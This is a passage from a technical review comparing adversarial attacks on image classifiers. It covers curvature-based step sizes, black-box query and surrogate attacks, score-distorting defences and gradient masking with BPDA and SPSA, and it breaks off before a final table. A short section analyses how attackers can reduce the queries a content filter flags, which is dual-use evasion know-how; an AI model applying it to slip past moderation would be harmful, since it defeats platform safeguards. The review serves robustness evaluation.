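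If the derivation of the step size held exactly, SORA would never shorten its steps on most of the networks in these tests. These networks use ReLU, so pᵀHp is never negative where the Hessian H exists. In a quadratic model with this Hessian, the slope never falls along p, so v would stay at 1 or above and α* would stay at its maximum. SORA can shorten its steps because it compares gradients at points far enough apart to have kinks between them. Catastrophic overfitting on ReLU networks must also depend on kinks, because the loss can't bend downwards anywhere else.

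SORA's gains depend on the data. On CIFAR-10, it used the maximum step almost throughout training, so the curvature estimate had little effect. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER, two other methods for preventing catastrophic overfitting, reached 1.9 per cent. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the curvature-based step size, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent. Removing the random choice of step for each coordinate lowered it by only 0.2 points. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA led AAER by only 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

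SORA is the clearest case here in which curvature is worth measuring, but it uses curvature to choose the step length and still takes the direction from the gradient. Training with a single step also leaves no opportunity to correct the attack, whereas an attacker who can take several steps would notice the falling slope when recomputing the gradient.

### An experiment that would settle the question

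A decisive test would give first-order and second-order attacks the same number of forward and backward passes, as AttackBench does, and keep the loss, starting points and projection the same. Four attacks would be enough:

- **Gradient:** APGD, with every pass spent on steps or restarts.
- **Gradient and Hessian:** a trust-region attack that pays for each Hessian product out of the same allowance.
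- **Smoothed gradient:** an attack that averages several nearby gradients before each step.
- **Smoothed gradient and Hessian:** the same attack, using those gradients to estimate curvature as well.

The researchers would run all four methods on ReLU and Swish versions of the same network, with and without adversarial training, at several budgets and with limits of perhaps 20, 200 and 2,000 passes. If the ordinary Hessian helps only on the Swish networks, the useful curvature comes from the activations. If only the smoothed Hessian helps on the ReLU networks, it comes from the kinks. If APGD matches or beats the other three in every test, recomputing the gradient is enough.

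The test would also need far more images than Torop and colleagues used. If two attacks have different outcomes on 5 per cent of images, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is about 1.6 percentage points with 200 images. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it is about 0.2 points, which is small enough for the test to detect a gain of one point.

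## Which search needs the fewest queries?

An attacker with a good surrogate may need only one query, to send the target the finished image. Without a surrogate, the attacker has to learn about the target by querying it. On Inception-v3, the published averages given earlier fell from 1,735 queries for natural evolution strategies (NES) in 2018 to 197 for Square Attack in 2020. These figures suggest that random search needs fewer queries than gradient estimation, but they come from tests that the attacks' own designers ran.

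### Twenty-nine attacks under the same limits

Zheng and colleagues ran 16 score-based and 13 hard-label attacks under the same limits. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images, one per class, with ε = 0.03 in ℓ∞ or 3 in ℓ2. They allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. When they redrew the images five times, the average results barely changed and the attacks ranked in the same order, although results for single images varied widely.

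Two attacks that use a surrogate, MCG and PRGF, did best among the score-based attacks on ResNet-50. Among the attacks without a surrogate, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, by flipping blocks of signs and keeping the flips that raise the loss. This makes it similar to Square Attack despite their different labels, because both compare the losses of candidate perturbations whose entries are mostly +ε or −ε.

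The benchmark omits CMA-ES, the strongest method in two of the evolutionary comparisons described earlier. NES is the only population-based search among the 16 score-based attacks, and Zheng and colleagues class it as a gradient estimator. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about evolutionary search, though it is good evidence about random search.

A surrogate-based attack, CISA, also led the hard-label group, in both targeted and untargeted attacks and under both norms. Among the rest, random searches needed clearly fewer queries than gradient estimators in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, and RayS was the best of the random searches. Sign-OPT's perturbations stayed large even after many queries. However, Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one, so a low rank under ℓ∞ may partly reflect an attack's poor fit to that norm.

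The perturbation budget matters as much as the choice of attack. At ε = 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31 per cent of images, and Moon's corner search on 27 per cent. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79 per cent, and every other score-based attack succeeded on all images. MCG's surrogate mainly reduces the number of queries, and it gave no visible advantage over Square Attack in final success at the smallest budget.

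### How averages hide failures

Zheng and colleagues plot most of their query counts instead of tabulating them. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) give exact figures for a smaller comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. They tested their attack, RIBA, against Square Attack and SimBA, with a limit of 10,000 queries. Their means and medians cover only successful attacks. The last column counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

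| Target | Access and budget | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Scores, ℓ∞, 8/255 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 | 252 |
| | | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 | 147 |
| | | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 | 107 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Scores, ℓ∞, 0.05 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 2,849 |
| | | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 260 |
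| | | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 317 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Scores, ℓ∞, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 | 2,888 |
| | | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 | 214 |
| | | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 | 311 |

Counting failed attacks, SimBA finds the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and Inception-v3 about equally hard to attack. The ordinary mean makes the transformer look easier because it leaves out failed attacks, and SimBA failed more often on the transformer.

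For an attack with success rate s, a mean of m queries when it succeeds and a limit of B, the mean over all images is sm + (1 − s)B. Dividing by s gives the queries spent for each success:

m + B(1 − s)/s.

For SimBA on Inception-v3, this is 3,359. Zheng and colleagues measure how hard a model is to attack by m/s, which omits the queries spent on failed attempts and would be only 1,848 here. By that measure, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, were harder targets than ResNet-50 for most attacks. That conclusion is probably safe, because attacks on those two models also failed more often, and the measure undercounts failures.

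The median has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how many queries the hardest images take. Krone and colleagues emphasise that RIBA's median on the transformer was 22.5 per cent lower than Square Attack's, but its mean was 52 per cent higher. On Inception-v3, they argue that RIBA is better on difficult images, because it averaged 2,069 queries on the hardest 5 per cent, against 2,779 for Square Attack. If those averages leave out failures, as the others do, RIBA saved about 35,500 queries on some 50 images. But it also failed on four more images than Square Attack did, and at 10,000 queries each, those failures used 40,000 queries, more than it saved.

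Small differences between mean query counts deserve little weight. Square Attack averaged 221 queries on Inception-v3 here and 197 in its original publication, and that gap is larger than the one between Square Attack and RIBA.

### Why a surrogate helps

Perturbations often transfer because models trained for the same task depend on many of the same patterns, including faint ones that people don't notice. The simplest transfer attack runs the basic iterative method on the surrogate, but the resulting perturbation tends to exploit details that only the surrogate has. Attackers reduce this overfitting by randomly transforming the image before computing each gradient, or by averaging the outputs of several surrogates.

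Zheng and colleagues found that most transfer attacks stopped improving after about 50 steps, and several that use momentum performed best at 10 steps and got worse with more. They attribute the decline to momentum accumulating too many old gradients, and reducing the step size largely prevented this decline.

Their best combination used varied image transformations and five surrogates. It succeeded on an average of 78.5 per cent of images across 17 ImageNet models at ε = 0.03, but those 17 included the five surrogates, on which the attack was effectively white-box. If it fooled those five on every image, it averaged 69.5 per cent on the other 12, which is still high for one query per image.

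Combining the surrogate with queries works on many of the remaining images. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's. For a 299-by-299 photograph, the earlier formula, √(n/d), implies that an attacker would have to measure about 2,700 random directions to match that. At two queries each, a single gradient estimate would take about 5,400 queries. The surrogate supplies its direction without any queries, and two are enough to check that it raises the target's loss. Adding 100 random directions would then raise the cosine only from 0.1 to about 0.102.

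This explains why BlackboxBench's leading attacks all use surrogates. It also means they start with information the other attacks don't have. The benchmark's query counts don't include the work of training the surrogates.

### When the surrogate is a poor match

Perturbations found on the weak surrogate in the ZOO experiments fooled the target only a quarter of the time. Perturbations from surrogates trained on the target's own data succeed much more often, but even these surrogates may not match the target closely enough for the attack to work.

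Zheng and colleagues tested all pairings of 12 ImageNet models from four families, two convolutional and two based on transformers. Perturbations transferred well within a family. Between families, the type of architecture predicted transfer poorly. For example, perturbations transferred well between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer.

How the models were trained mattered more. Transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models was extremely low. With one attack, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, not the ordinary ResNet-50, despite its identical architecture. Zheng and colleagues found that the two kinds of model are sensitive to different spatial frequencies, so a perturbation concentrated at frequencies that affect one kind has little effect on the other.

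They also propose adversarial divergence, a measure of how closely the surrogate matches the target. It compares the perturbations that fool each model, using a normalised Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their tests, low divergence was associated with high transfer. An attacker could use the measure to choose among surrogates, but would first have to query the target to find out which perturbations fool it.

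A bad surrogate does limited harm if the attacker checks it. If its gradient has a cosine of 0.01 with the target's gradient, about 27 random directions are just as informative, so the attacker can abandon the surrogate after a few queries. An attacker who searches only among directions that the surrogate suggests cannot do this. When Zheng and colleagues attacked defended ImageNet models, MCG had the highest success rate of the score-based attacks, only 10 to 15 per cent lower than on the ordinary ResNet-50. Since plain transfer to adversarially trained models is so poor, queries to the target probably accounted for much of this success.

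### Learning a surrogate during the attack

An attacker without a ready-made surrogate can fit one to the target's answers. RIBA does this with two components from reinforcement learning. The critic is a small neural network that predicts how good a perturbation is, and the actor is a set of Gaussian distributions, one per coordinate, that generates perturbations. After five random perturbations to start the record, the attack works as follows:

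1. Draw w from the actor, set δ = ε tanh w, and query the target on x + δ.
2. Stop if the model makes an error. Otherwise, store w with its reward, the margin computed from log-probabilities.
3. Train the critic on the stored results, with 40 updates.
4. Adjust the actor with 120 updates, following the critic's gradient towards higher predicted rewards while keeping some spread for exploration.
5. Repeat from step 1.

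None of the 160 updates requires a query. RIBA avoids most of the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning. Each episode lasts one step, so there are no delayed rewards, and the critic in effect approximates the loss around a single image. Its one hidden layer of six units is enough to give the actor a useful gradient. RIBA therefore belongs with the attacks that estimate gradients, although unlike NES it reuses every past query.

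RIBA's advantage over Square Attack is clearest on ResNet-18, the model on which Krone and colleagues tuned its settings. Computing the reward from probabilities instead of log-probabilities raised the average from 107 queries to 579. RIBA can also send perturbations in batches. With batches of eight, it needed 24 calls to the model instead of 107, but about 190 queries in total, so batching helps only if the service charges by the call or is slow to respond.

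On one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models available, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD with 10,000 steps. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so the test can't show that the two attacks are equally strong.

Bayesian optimisation also fits a model to past queries, but its model gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution for the loss at every point and therefore for its slope in every direction. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to minimise a loss in two stages. The attacker first makes the queries that most reduce uncertainty about the gradient at the current point, then steps in the direction where the loss, if it decreases, is expected to decrease most.

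Earlier methods chose the direction most likely to lower the loss. Suwandi and Yin object that this ignores how far the loss falls. A slope of −2 with a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 are both 97.7 per cent likely to be negative, but the expected decrease is ten times larger for the first. Their rule instead scores each direction by its expected decrease, given that the loss does decrease, and so ignores the chance of an increase. A direction with an expected slope of +0.5 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 2.2, higher than the 2.0 for a nearly certain slope of −2, although it is more likely to raise the loss than to lower it. The rule is therefore safe only after the first stage has removed most of the uncertainty.

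GRAPE averaged 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, while random search needed 1,971 and 3,222. NEST-BO came second, with averages of 719 and 1,123. It estimates the Hessian as well as the gradient, and it needed fewer queries than three Bayesian methods that use only the gradient (827 to 981 on MNIST). Curvature may therefore help within this family, but GRAPE's way of using the gradient helped more.

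Suwandi and Yin's test used a CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255, and didn't include Square Attack. In Krone and colleagues' test, Square Attack averaged 147 queries at 8/255 on a network of the same design. The networks and images differed, but an attack with a much larger budget should need fewer queries, not more. GRAPE is the best Bayesian optimiser in its test, but there is no evidence yet that it competes with the best attacks.

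Even a white-box attacker has to estimate gradients from repeated measurements when a quantum classifier is too hard to simulate on ordinary computers. In *When cheap gradients fail*, Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) calculate that the number of measurements needed for a one-step attack on such a classifier, with a fixed budget, grows at least with the square of the input dimension.

### Queries that trigger an alarm

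Counting queries gives them all equal weight, but when an attacker is trying to get a prohibited image past a content filter, each image the filter flags may count towards a ban. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of a social network that allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about ten violations. Around half the queries in a typical hard-label attack use images that the filter would flag, so the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts.

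Earlier "stealthy" attacks minimised only the flagged queries and treated the rest as free. They could send about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. In the example, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the daily limit on the others would use up about 400. Salmani and colleagues instead minimise

total cost = c × flagged queries + unflagged queries,

where c is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. They change the two parts of hard-label attacks that use the most queries.

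The first change is to bisection, which normally tests the midpoint between the original image and a misclassified one. Salmani and colleagues test a point only 1/(c + 1) of the way from the misclassified image to the original, where the filter is unlikely to flag it. With c = 9, a flagged query counts as nine unflagged ones. If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, one query in ten is flagged, so the expected weighted count per query is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, against 5 for the midpoint. Each query narrows the interval less, but the weighted count for the whole search is about 23 per cent lower. In a test with c = 1,000, the weighted count for ordinary bisection was about 2.5 times that for their method.

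Salmani and colleagues' split does not quite minimise the expected cost, although they say it does. Under the same assumption about the boundary, testing 18 per cent of the way along lowers that cost by about 7 per cent when c = 9. When c = 1,000, the best point is about 0.5 per cent of the way along instead of 0.1 per cent, and testing there would lower the cost by roughly a quarter.

The second change is to gradient estimation. HopSkipJump samples around a point on the boundary, where about half the queries are flagged. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the sample a little further from the original image, so that fewer queries are flagged, and give the flagged ones more weight in the average. They report query totals, with flagged queries counted more heavily, and perturbation sizes up to 40 per cent lower than those of existing attacks in some settings. Both changes can be added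 to several hard-label attacks, so they alter the ranking more than they favour any one attack. An attack that uses few queries can still rank poorly if most of them are flagged.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can make queries less useful by distorting the model's answers. One defence, RND, adds random noise to each input, so an attacker may rank two similar candidates in the wrong order. Another, AAA, changes the scores but keeps the predicted class. Zheng and colleagues found that RND mostly increased the number of queries, while adversarial training left query counts about the same but stopped more attacks. They found that AAA reduced attack success rates within fewer queries, and call it an ideal lightweight defence.

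That conclusion came from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) shows how easily an attacker can adapt. The attacker wants to reduce the lead, which is the score of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up, to zero. AAA-linear, the simplest form of AAA, divides the possible leads into intervals and reverses the order within each, so that a reduction in the true lead within an interval looks like an increase. An attacker who suspects this can prefer candidates that look worse. In a second form, AAA-sine, the reported lead rises with the true lead in some stretches and falls in others, and an attacker can beat it by switching direction whenever the search stalls.

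Fu and colleagues' own defence, DLD, makes both directions unreliable. It also divides the leads into intervals, here of length 6. For a true lead of B + r, where B is the bottom of the interval, it reports one of two values:

upper: B + 1.8 + 0.7r

lower: B + 1.8 − 0.3r

The choice alternates between narrow bands of r. Suppose the true lead is 5 and falls in a lower band, so the reported lead is 0.3. If the attacker finds a better candidate with a true lead of 4, the reported lead is either 4.6 or 0.6. Both look worse than 0.3, so the attacker rejects the improvement. An attacker who estimates gradients from small differences is also misled, because the slope has the wrong sign throughout every lower band.

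Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet images with Square Attack at ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows WideResNet-50's remaining accuracy under three versions of the attack. The "reversing" version switches direction when the search stalls, and the "annealing" version sometimes accepts worse candidates, but less often as the search goes on.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | RND | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
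|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 46.4% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.5% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Reversing removes most of AAA-linear's protection and has almost no effect on DLD. The annealing version leaves 58.1 per cent accuracy even on the undefended model, so it is a weak attack with or without a defence. DLD's 60.9 per cent accuracy against it is therefore little evidence of how DLD would perform against a strong adaptive attack.

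Fu and colleagues also prove that an ordinary attack has an exponentially small chance of success against a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the original lead is at least one full interval and that each new candidate changes the lead only slightly. If no candidate could change the lead by more than 0.5, the chance would be at most 0.5¹¹, or about one in 2,000. In the experiment, ordinary Square Attack succeeded against this version on 29.8 per cent of images. The assumptions often fail because Square Attack's early moves are large and some images start with a small lead.

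An attacker can also get around any defence that changes only the scores by using just the predicted labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD has no effect on these hard-label attacks. In the DPAttack comparison, RayS and ADBA each fooled ResNet-50 on about nine images in ten within 1,000 queries at the same ε. If WideResNet-50 is similarly vulnerable, hard-label attacks would leave it far less accurate than the table suggests. DLD also makes the scores understate the model's confidence, which misleads honest users. A lead of 5 means that the model gives the top class about 148 times the probability of the runner-up, and a reported lead of 0.3 reduces this ratio to 1.35.

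Noise and adversarial training weaken some hard-label attacks much more than others. In Zheng and colleagues' targeted tests on defended models, Opt and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. Three attacks derived from HopSkipJump succeeded on around 40 per cent of images, while RayS and another random search, SFA, succeeded on more than 70 per cent. Noise probably hurts the weaker attacks more because they depend on precise distances to the boundary. One wrong label during bisection sends the search into the wrong half of the interval, and later queries can't correct the mistake.

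Detectors that look for related queries are harder to evade. Every candidate in a fixed-budget attack lies within ε of the same image, so any two differ by at most 2ε in each coordinate. DPAttack showed that random noise can hide this similarity from a detector such as Blacklight, but otherwise an attacker's best protection is to send very few queries. Detection therefore hurts long gradient-estimation and evolutionary searches most, while a transfer attack that succeeds on its first query gives the detector nothing to compare.

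### A fairer comparison

A decisive comparison would use the same target models, images, norm and feedback for every attack, and plot the success rate against the number of queries at several values of ε. These curves would show both failures and slow successes, so there would be no need to choose between the mean and median query count. The attacks should include full CMA-ES, Square Attack, SignHunter, RIBA and GRAPE, and their designers should tune them on models that aren't in the test. The targets should include both convolutional networks and transformers, because the stripes Square Attack starts with suit convolutional networks.

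Surrogate attacks belong in a separate group because they start with more information. Each attack should be run with a surrogate trained on the target's data, one trained on different data, and one that differs from the target in whether it had adversarial training. If MCG beats Square Attack only with the first surrogate, its lead comes from access to the training data, but if it also wins with the other two, its lead comes from a better search.

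When the target is defended, researchers should give every attack the same number of queries to work out how the defence behaves, and let score-based attackers switch to labels. They should also record how many queries the target flags, so that readers can recalculate the ranking with their own penalty for each flagged query.

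## Which search succeeds when gradients are misleading?

Some models resist gradient attacks without being robust. Adversarial perturbations exist within the budget, but an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't find them because it is zero, random or pointing the wrong way. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is the best argument for evolutionary and random search, which don't use the gradient. But an attacker who has the weights can also work out why the gradient is misleading and correct it.

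### How models mask their gradients

One cause of misleading gradients is a saturated loss, such as cross-entropy when the model is so certain of the right class that the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein ran APGD on one such CIFAR-10 model, which kept 89.5 per cent accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.5 per cent when it used their rescaled margin loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same problem even with a perturbation budget large enough to turn any image into any other. An iterative attack using cross-entropy still left a small network 16 per cent accurate, when a working attack would have reduced its accuracy to zero.

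Gradients can also mislead when a processing step has no useful derivative. Many defences process the image before classifying it, for example by rounding pixel values or applying JPEG compression. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass returns a gradient of zero.

Randomness has a similar effect. If the model resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient computed at one size may not help the attack at another.

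Finally, a gradient can vanish or explode in a long computation. Some defences run an optimisation loop on each image, and the backward pass multiplies together one factor per step. If every factor is 0.5, the product is too small for single precision after 160 steps, and if every factor is 2, it is too large after 128.

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without any such component, as in the catastrophic overfitting described earlier.

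### A loss shaped like a staircase

Suppose the input is a single number x, and the model rounds it down to a multiple of 0.1 before using it. The loss is the rounded value, and the model makes an error when the loss reaches 0.6. The attacker starts at x = 0.43 and can change x by at most ε = 0.2, so the attack succeeds at any x from 0.6 to 0.63.

| Method | Calculation at x = 0.43 | Result |
|---|---|---|
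| Exact gradient | The slope is 0 | No direction |
| Finite difference, h = 0.001 | (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.002 = 0 | No direction |
| Finite difference, h = 0.1 | (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 1 | Move up |
| Random proposal within ε | 32.5% chance of a higher loss, 7.5% chance of an error | An error within 30 draws, nine times in ten |
| Gradient of a stand-in, the line L = x | The slope is 1 | Move up |

A finite difference therefore works on a staircase only if its test distance is comparable to the width of a stair. This requirement is looser for images because they have many coordinates. If all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image had stairs of width 0.1, a paired test at h = 0.001 would straddle an edge in about 61 of them (2 per cent). The loss would then usually change, although the estimate would be noisy.

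The last row keeps the gradient attack and replaces only the part of the model that spoils it.

### Repairing the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up.

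The main repair is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the troublesome step and f the classifier that follows it. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the defended model as it is, including g, to get f(g(x)).
2. On the backward pass, use the derivative of a smooth function that resembles g.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step and repeat.

JPEG compression changes an image only slightly, so the identity function can replace it on the backward pass. The approximate gradient is then the gradient of f at the compressed image g(x). This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real function. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

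Thermometer encoding is a real staircase. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replace each entry with the ramp min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel has passed that level. (They write that rounding the ramp down recovers the encoding. It would give all zeros, and rounding up is correct, but the attack uses only the slope.)

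When a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. When a defence runs an optimisation loop, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the loop leaves unchanged, which removes the loop from the calculation.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after repair |
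|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| JPEG compression, cropping and similar transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The Mądry group's network, without the encoding, kept 47 per cent accuracy against perturbations of the same maximum size. The thermometer network was trained against a weaker attack, so its training did not include the perturbations that BPDA finds.

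The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. BPDA succeeded on 45 per cent of digits. The count of seven also includes a detector that its designers had not proposed as a defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded it with high-confidence perturbations made without knowledge of the detector, so that result provides little evidence about repairing gradients.

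### Dropping the gradient

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) published similar findings in the same month but used a different method. They attacked the whole defended model with SPSA, which estimates slopes from outputs at randomly shifted points. The attacker doesn't need to know which part of the model masks the gradient or design a stand-in for that part.

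SPSA reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet model with JPEG compression from 15 per cent to zero at ε = 2/255. On CIFAR-10, it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75 to 10 per cent at ε = 8/255. The starting figures are accuracies under attacks that Uesato and colleagues generated on the undefended model and transferred to the defended one, as researchers had often done to test such defences.

They also used gradients to break two defences. One used a neural network to clean each image before classification. That network is differentiable, so PGD could be run through the whole system, which reduced accuracy from 75 per cent to zero. The other randomly resized and padded each image, and its accuracy fell from 36 to 1 per cent when the attacker followed the average gradient. Only two of these four defences needed a gradient-free attack.

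Uesato and colleagues didn't expect adversarially trained models to mask their gradients, but they used SPSA to check. SPSA measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, which can be more informative than the slope at a point when the loss surface is very uneven. It reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 51 per cent, while PGD reduced it to 47 per cent. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. The result supports the view that PGD is close to the best attack on a differentiable classifier, though Uesato and colleagues call it "far from conclusive".

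BPDA, which repairs the gradient, and SPSA, which is gradient-free, gave similar results on the defences where both were tried. PixelDefend kept 9 per cent accuracy under BPDA and 10 per cent under SPSA, and accuracy with JPEG compression fell to zero under both. The two research groups used different versions of PixelDefend, so the one-point gap doesn't show which attack is stronger.

The two approaches differ mainly in which mistake they risk. Repairing the gradients depends on the attacker correctly diagnosing why they mislead, and a poor approximation of the gradient can make a weak model look strong. Gradient-free search avoids that problem but, according to Uesato and colleagues, is orders of magnitude less efficient. It was so slow on PixelDefend that they thought a longer run might find more errors.

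Randomness in a model favours repairing the gradients over searching without them. Croce and Hein tested a randomised CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, averaging 20 runs of the model for each step of each attack. APGD with averaged gradients left 48.8 per cent accuracy, and Square Attack left 78.6 per cent. Square Attack was given a reduced limit of 1,000 steps, which may explain some of the gap, but noise also hides the small improvements it looks for.

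Some newer defences still mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested models that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Against another model, which reconstructs more realistic images, attacks using the true gradient were the best or a close second, so masking probably doesn't explain its robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, describes a simpler problem with defences that clean images with a diffusion model. The usual software miscalculated the gradient through the diffusion steps, an error that a later tool, DiffBreak, corrects.

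### AutoAttack's gradient-free quarter

A tester often doesn't know in advance whether a model masks its gradients. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to work without any tuning, hedges by combining four attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on the rescaled margin loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, the successor to DeepFool that looks for the smallest perturbation, also with nine target classes.
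- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. In the standard implementation, each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Croce and Hein included Square Attack because it uses no gradient, exact or estimated, and should therefore fail on different models from the rest. The query counts in *Adversarial Frontiers* imply that an image that survives the whole suite takes a little under 10,000 passes, about half of them for Square Attack.

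Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models but don't report the suite without Square Attack. Their figures do set a limit on its contribution, which can't exceed the gap between the best single gradient attack and the full suite. The table gives that limit in percentage points of robust accuracy:

| Models | Number | Median limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, except the model below | 30 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
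| CIFAR-10 with k-winners-take-all | 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 3 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ℓ2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The exception on CIFAR-10 is a network with a k-winners-take-all layer, which keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever the ranking changes. FAB failed on every image, the better version of APGD reduced accuracy to 32.3 per cent, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4 per cent. With twice the queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8 per cent on a sample of 500 images.

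On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine models and tied on the ninth. On three of the nine, it brought accuracy below what the designers had claimed, which no single gradient attack did.

Elsewhere, gradient attacks accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. AutoAttack lowered the claimed accuracy by more than ten points for 13 of the 49 models, and in all 13 cases the best gradient attack alone lowered it by more than ten points. Most of these defences had looked strong because earlier attacks used a poor loss or step size, which a better gradient attack can fix.

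### Reading the warning signs

Comparing attacks can also help to diagnose masking. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

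Each of these signs is good evidence of masking, but a model that shows none of them may still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They found that it misses masking in some defences that inject random noise.

Researchers still use the signs this way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports its defended network's accuracy under each part of AutoAttack and treats the weakness of Square Attack as evidence against gradient masking. Croce and Hein's table contains a counterexample, a CIFAR-10 model with a claimed accuracy of 58.6 per cent. Its accuracy was 59.1 per cent under APGD on cross-entropy and 64.2 per cent under Square Attack, so those two attacks alone would have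 revealed no problem. The full suite reduced accuracy to 29.4 per cent, mostly because of FAB and the rescaled margin loss. In this case, a second gradient attack with a different loss was a better check than a gradient-free one.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

*RobustBench* uses AutoAttack as its standard test and has published more than 120 evaluations. It also lists the best-known accuracy from any other attack and flags results that may be unreliable. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models at the time of publication, adding another multi-target gradient attack lowered the accuracy measured with AutoAttack by at most 0.06 points.

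These small gaps partly reflect the entry rules. *RobustBench* excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components or run an optimisation loop on each input. The stated reason is that such defences usually need attacks designed for each case. BPDA is hard to standardise, and zeroth-order attacks are weaker than gradient attacks where both work. These exclusions are sensible for a leaderboard, but they remove most of the models on which a gradient-free attack would matter. AutoAttack's results on RobustBench are therefore not a fair test of whether Square Attack is useful enough to justify the queries it uses.

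### An ensemble with no gradient-free attack

*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, comes close to testing whether the suite can do without it. It builds ensembles of minimum-norm attacks under a fixed allowance of forward and backward passes. The procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that most improves the average result per extra query. The measure is AttackBench's optimality score, which covers the whole curve of accuracy against budget. The ensembles were fitted on 17 defended models and then tested on 13 others, with these results:

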